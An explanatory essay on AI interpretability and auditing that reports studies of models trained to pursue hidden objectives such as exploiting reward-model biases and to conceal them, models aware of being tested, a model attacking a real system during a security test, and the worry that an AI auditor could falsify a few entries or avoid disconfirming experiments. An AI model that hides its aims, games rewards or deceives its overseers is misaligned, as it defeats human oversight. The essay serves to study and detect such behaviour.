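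Engineered systems can also have several correct descriptions. Chip designers may read the same gate as "not both" or as "neither", depending on whether a high or low voltage stands for 1. This is a good reply to objections based on autoencoders that divide the same region differently, or on the dispute over whether the Clock and the Pizza are one algorithm or two. It is a weaker reply to the XOR results, because Méloux and colleagues had already excluded explanations that differed only by swapping 0 and 1, and compared explanations at the same level of detail.

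Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) suggests how to think about rival explanations that remain. He imagined pictures of black squares printed with varying amounts of random error. In his view, a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the picture than a list of every dot. One observer may prefer a simple description with many exceptions, and another a more complicated one with fewer. If both could make money betting on what comes next, Dennett saw no need for a deeper fact that makes one of them right. His main subject was beliefs, but he also discussed the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a simple rule. People can predict much of what happens in it by following moving shapes called gliders and ignoring the individual cells.

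By this standard, both of the XOR programs that passed every swap are good descriptions if they also predict what the network does in untested cases. Méloux and colleagues mention a similar case in physics, where two formulations of mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. An autoencoder trained on a random network may also have found a real pattern, but it comes from the text and so doesn't explain anything the network has learned.

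Dennett allowed that two rival descriptions could both be useful even when they predict different things, since each might do well overall and make its own mistakes. That is harder to accept for an engineer who needs to know whether a network will fail on a particular input, because she can't rely on both descriptions if they disagree about it. For example, someone who applied the Clock formula to a Pizza network would expect it to be equally sure of every sum, and would be wrong when the two numbers being added lie on opposite sides of the circle.

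## What current explanations can predict, and whether AI can do the explaining

An engineer can compare two descriptions of a network by checking which better predicts its next failure. Researchers have begun to test explanations of language models this way, on tasks that require very different amounts of knowledge. Explaining a past incident requires understanding only the part of the computation that led to it. Detecting a known problem requires one reliable sign of it. Ruling out unknown problems requires accounting for everything in the model that could cause one, so only this task needs high coverage.

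### A model with a hidden objective

The exercise that encouraged Amodei was an early test. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. They first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

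Four teams who knew none of this looked for anything worrying in the model. Three had the weights and the training data, and all of them found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and failed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searched the training data and tried to trick the model into revealing the objective. Because they could use all these methods, their success doesn't show how much they needed to look inside the model.

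AI agents can help answer that, because they can repeat the audit many times without remembering the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent found the objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fix on an early idea. Combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to finding the objective. However, the sparse autoencoder helped only if its training text included the invented documents, so it may have been mainly an indirect way to search them.

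*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) repeated the audit with a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. Agents with this tool could find the objective without any training data, while autoencoders trained on general text didn't help. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read a description of its activations that included known biases of reward models. The tool didn't help agents find many more odd behaviors, but it helped them connect the behaviors to a cause. This depended on reading the right layer, since descriptions from a version trained on a later layer often included particular biases but never reward models.

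Results from one model may not apply to others, so for *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a secret loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An agent that could only chat with the models found the behavior about 37% of the time. The best tools, which had a second model write a wide variety of prompts, raised this to over 50% without looking inside the tested model. Tools that read activations had mixed results. They often found the right evidence, but the agent ignored it or drew the wrong conclusion.

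Even so, the internal tools sometimes made a large difference. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In one group of models that had learned to argue against AI regulation, an agent with an oracle found the behavior 88% of the time, and an agent without one never did. The benefit depends on the problem. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), which planted biases in models that give clinical advice, all three internal tools helped an agent find biases about race, but steering made it worse at finding biases about age.

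In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tried auditing a fine-tuned model, one given extra training for a narrow purpose, by comparing each of its neurons with the same neuron before that training. This helped an auditor find behaviors that the training had planted. They also studied methods meant to make a model forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most seemed to hide the knowledge instead. Someone who tested only the model's answers could have concluded that the knowledge was gone. But the comparison requires an earlier copy of the model, and auditors can't use it to find a problem that the earlier copy already had.

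### Predicting ordinary behavior

Planted behaviors may be unusually easy to find. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied odd behaviors that nobody had planted. For example, they asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain a program with a function called randomNum. In 26 of 30 responses, the model misstated the range of numbers the function returns. The names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min", apparently caused the mistake, since the model made it in only 1 of 30 responses when the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

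The team ran thousands of experiments like this and used them to test whether explanations help with prediction. Claude Opus 4.8 saw a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and estimated how likely the change was to alter the behavior substantially. In some runs, it could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions, or those of GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

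The tools' reports usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but hardly ever connected them. For changes that affected behavior, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly included the cause in only 0.6% of cases. In the audits, a concept such as reward models stands out because it is unrelated to a conversation about recipes. But "max" and "min" are to be expected in a conversation about a program, so finding them in the activations doesn't show that they caused the mistake.

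A design explanation has to predict what a network will do with new inputs, and these tools didn't help people do that. The result counts less against explanations that trace how parts combine, because Karvonen and colleagues tested only tools that read activations and didn't let the predictor change anything inside the model. Gao's team used a circuit to predict a new failure: their model would miscount brackets in long lists. However, they had trained that model to be readable.

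### Explaining what has already happened

Researchers have had more success with particular incidents. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Natural language descriptions of its activations suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker long before it began to reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected a fault in the training data, and found examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

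In another case, the researchers gave the model a sum with the answer 491 and a faulty calculator that returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the sum while reading the question and used its own result over the calculator's. An attribution graph supported this, as the model's own answer influenced the output more than the calculator's did.

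Karvonen and colleagues point out that Claude Opus could guess both causes just from a description of the behavior. The tools led investigators to good hypotheses, but a well-informed colleague might have done so too. In both cases, the researchers also had other evidence to check the hypothesis against, which made the explanations more trustworthy than the descriptions alone.

That kind of evidence is harder to get for questions about what a model believed. Lindsey reports that his team has put significant effort into investigating unwanted behavior by AI systems, including recent cybersecurity incidents and one during cybersecurity testing that involved the UK's AI Security Institute. He writes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its context drove the decision.

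Suppose a model attacks a real system during a security test. It might believe it is in a simulation, or it might suspect the system is real and carry on anyway. The model may send the same commands in both cases, but developers would need to fix different things, and evidence from activations could help them tell the two cases apart.

Nobody can look up a model's true beliefs to check such an explanation, but researchers can check whether their measure changes when it should. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for a measure of whether a model is aware of being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, their tool found signs of this awareness in more than 5% of Claude Opus 4.6's responses, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned it. The signs became more common when the team steered the model towards thinking it was in a test, and generally less common when the team made the prompts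 more realistic. These results support using the tool to compare evaluations, but they don't show that the rates it measures are the true rates.

### Detecting a known problem

Developers who know what they are looking for can collect examples of it and train a probe on them. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well probes and sparse autoencoders detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They expected the autoencoder to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on coincidences in its training examples.

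They trained the detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different collections and used new tricks for getting around safeguards. Some of the harmless prompts looked harmful, such as one asking for synonyms of words in a dangerous request. Each detector's score was the probability that it would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompts and about 0.999 on the new ones.

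No single feature of the autoencoder could fit even the training examples. Detectors that combined about 20 features did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. The autoencoder had also lost relevant information. Probes that used its reconstruction of the activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts than probes that used the original activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a conference paper from the same year, likewise found that adding autoencoders to a set of simple methods did not consistently improve results.

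The autoencoder did help the DeepMind team find a flaw in its data. One of the features that best separated the two groups seemed to respond to question marks, and it worked because all the questions in the training examples were harmless. The team removed such differences before training the final detectors, so the probe's excellent score was partly due to the autoencoder.

Companies already use probes in this way. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run probes as a first check for attempts to get around safeguards, because probes take little computation. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect when a model is cheating on a task to get a better score. These probes don't require a design explanation, because they only have to find a direction that accompanies harmful requests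 or cheating. But companies can train a probe only for a problem they have thought of and can find examples of.

### Ruling out an unknown one

If an audit finds nothing, the chance that the model still has a hidden problem depends on how likely a problem was beforehand, *p*, and on the share of such problems that the audit would find, *d*. Assuming that the audit never raises a false alarm,

chance of a problem after a clean audit = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

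Suppose that 10% of models have a hidden problem. If an audit finds half of these problems, about as many as the best tools on AuditBench, a clean result lowers the chance that a model has one from 10% to 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 5.3%. If the audit finds 99% of them, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.1%. So a clean result from today's tools should reassure developers a little, and only much better tools could come close to ruling a problem out.

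Even this calculation is generous, because nobody knows *d* for real problems. Anthropic says one of the two main difficulties with auditing is that developers can't tell whether an audit caught everything. Researchers can plant behaviors in a model and count how many the auditors find, but this measures *d* only for problems like the planted ones. To be confident about the rest, auditors would have to know that they had examined every part of the model that could produce harmful behavior. Attribution graphs currently don't satisfactorily explain even most of the individual answers researchers have tried them on.

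### AI that labels parts

Nobody could examine a large model this thoroughly by hand, so AI would have to do most of it. OpenAI made the first large attempt with *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. Then, given only that explanation and other passages, it predicted how active the neuron would be on each token. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The team did this for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and most of the explanations were poor.

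By November 2026, AI agents could run their own experiments. To test whether a neuron detects ships, an agent can write new passages about ships, trains and water and see which ones activate the neuron. The agents that Tigges and colleagues used at Goodfire worked this way, and their descriptions were good enough to repair much of the damage from removing a neuron. The descriptions were most accurate for strong activations.

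The score such a label gets depends on the scoring method. Correlation ignores scale, so predictions of 1, 2 and 3 get a perfect score for activations of 10, 20 and 30. Putting the predicted values into the network, as Tigges and colleagues did, would expose this error. Both methods test whether a description predicts when a part is active, but not whether it describes what the part does. For example, the two features for "green" in Claude were active on the same word, but only one affected the answer.

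Averages over many parts can also mislead. Smith and colleagues describe an imaginary autoencoder in which most features detect one particular pair of words and a few unreadable features do everything else. Suppose there are 990 readable features, each active on one token in 10,000, and 10 unreadable ones that are active on every token. The average feature is 99% readable. But if we weight features by how often they are active, the figure is

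(990 × 0.0001) ÷ (990 × 0.0001 + 10) ≈ 1%

A person who looked at the features active on an ordinary sentence would be able to read almost none of them.

### AI that describes activations

Natural language autoencoders replace short labels with whole paragraphs. They consist of two language models, which start as copies of the model under study:

1. One reads a list of activations, *h*, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
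2. The other reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations, producing *h′*.
3. Training rewards the first for descriptions that let the second reconstruct *h* accurately, and trains the second to do it better.

The score compares the error with that of always guessing the average activations:

score = 1 − (average squared difference between h and h′) ÷ (average squared difference between h and its average)

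If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the descriptions reduce it to 3, the score is 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached scores of 0.6 to 0.8.

A description can score well without being true or even readable. To encourage readable descriptions, the team first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Some early attempts without this step produced garbled text while the score went up. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in their plain meaning rather than in a private code that the two models developed and hid in ordinary sentences.

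The descriptions still contain many false details. For a passage about Korean royal records, the tool named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes or appeared again at neighboring tokens. People can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they have no similar way to check claims about the model's thoughts. Editing a description and seeing whether the model's behavior changes to match helps. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and steering the model accordingly produced the intended change about half the time.

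Activation oracles have another weakness, because the wording of a question can suggest an answer. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, rewording the question changed an oracle's scores by as much as 10%. Like the Jacobian lens, both kinds of tool show what is present at one point in the network but not the steps that produced it.

Models might also be able to explain themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a change to the prompt would alter their own behavior, and the models became about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. But a different model trained on the same examples predicted their behavior equally well. The models had learned how they tend to behave, and there was no sign that they were using information about their internal workings.

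### An explanation that nobody can read

Suppose AI agents someday write a correct account of a large language model, with an entry for every neuron and every important connection. The account would be far too long for anyone to read. Would people then understand the model, or would only the AI agents?

Mathematicians had a similar argument about the four-color theorem, which says that four colors are enough to color any map so that no neighboring countries match. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and had a computer check them, which was more than anyone could do by hand. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians must be able to survey a proof, that is, read it and check each step. Nobody had surveyed this one, so he thought that accepting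 it meant relying partly on empirical evidence that computers are reliable, as in an experiment.

Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof, and isn't part of what makes it one. On his view, computers just extend what people can check. In 2005, Georges Gonthier had a general-purpose proof checker verify a version of the whole proof, which answered most remaining doubts about whether it was correct. But the mathematician William Thurston had already written in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the controversy reflected a desire to understand the proof as well as to know that the theorem is true.

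One argument for counting the AI's account as understanding is that the maintainers of a large operating system understand it together, although none of them knows all of it. If AI could correctly answer any question about a model's parts, people could predict and repair the model as well as if they had read the whole account. That is enough for Dennett's design stance, since a clock's user doesn't need to know about its gears.

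The opposing argument is that a maintainer who doubts a colleague's answer can check it by reading the code, while someone who can't follow an AI's answer can rely only on the AI's past success. That makes the AI an oracle in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense. People who distrusted one model would end up trusting another, possibly a copy of the first, as in a natural language autoencoder.

The disagreement is partly about what kind of account the AI would produce. If people could follow any single entry in it, they would be in the same position as the operating system's maintainers. But if the entries used concepts no person could grasp, people might know the account was correct and still not understand the model. It isn't yet clear which is more likely, because current labels cover the parts people find easiest to describe.

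Mathematicians can also state the theorem exactly, and a proof checker can verify each step no matter who found the proof. Nobody knows how to state "this language model has no hidden aims" that precisely. Gross and colleagues produced checkable proofs about small networks, but these concerned how often the networks picked the largest number, which is easy to define.

### How people could check the AI's work

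Without a proof checker, people can use tests whose results don't depend on the judgment of the AI that wrote the explanation. Karvonen and colleagues' experiments are a good example. An AI proposes that certain words in a prompt caused a behavior, and the researchers change those words and count how often the behavior occurs. The count is valid even if the AI is biased or not very capable. A full investigation costs a dollar or two. The researchers rely on these counts rather than the AI's written explanations, many of which are probably partly wrong. But an AI that chooses its own experiments could still avoid those most likely to prove it wrong.

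People or other AI systems therefore have to decide which experiments to run and what the results mean. The audits give some reason to doubt that AI can do this alone. Sheshadri and colleagues found that an agent could see a model's hidden behavior and still dismiss it as incidental, or pursue a nonexistent problem because of a tool's misleading output. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, automated auditors working alone also missed subtle sabotage, so people had to read the transcripts.

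An AI's explanations can also mislead other AI systems. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behavior in writing. The explanations helped weak models predict that behavior, but they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong, and these misled strong models. AI may not become a good judge of explanations as it gets better at writing them, because recognizing a false explanation is a different skill from writing a convincing one.

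People could also check a random sample of the AI's entries. If they check 300 and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the entries are wrong, because a catalog with 1% errors would pass this check only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Such a catalog would be very useful for most purposes. But if it covered 30 million features, 1% would be 300,000 entries, and to conceal something, an AI might need to falsify only a few.
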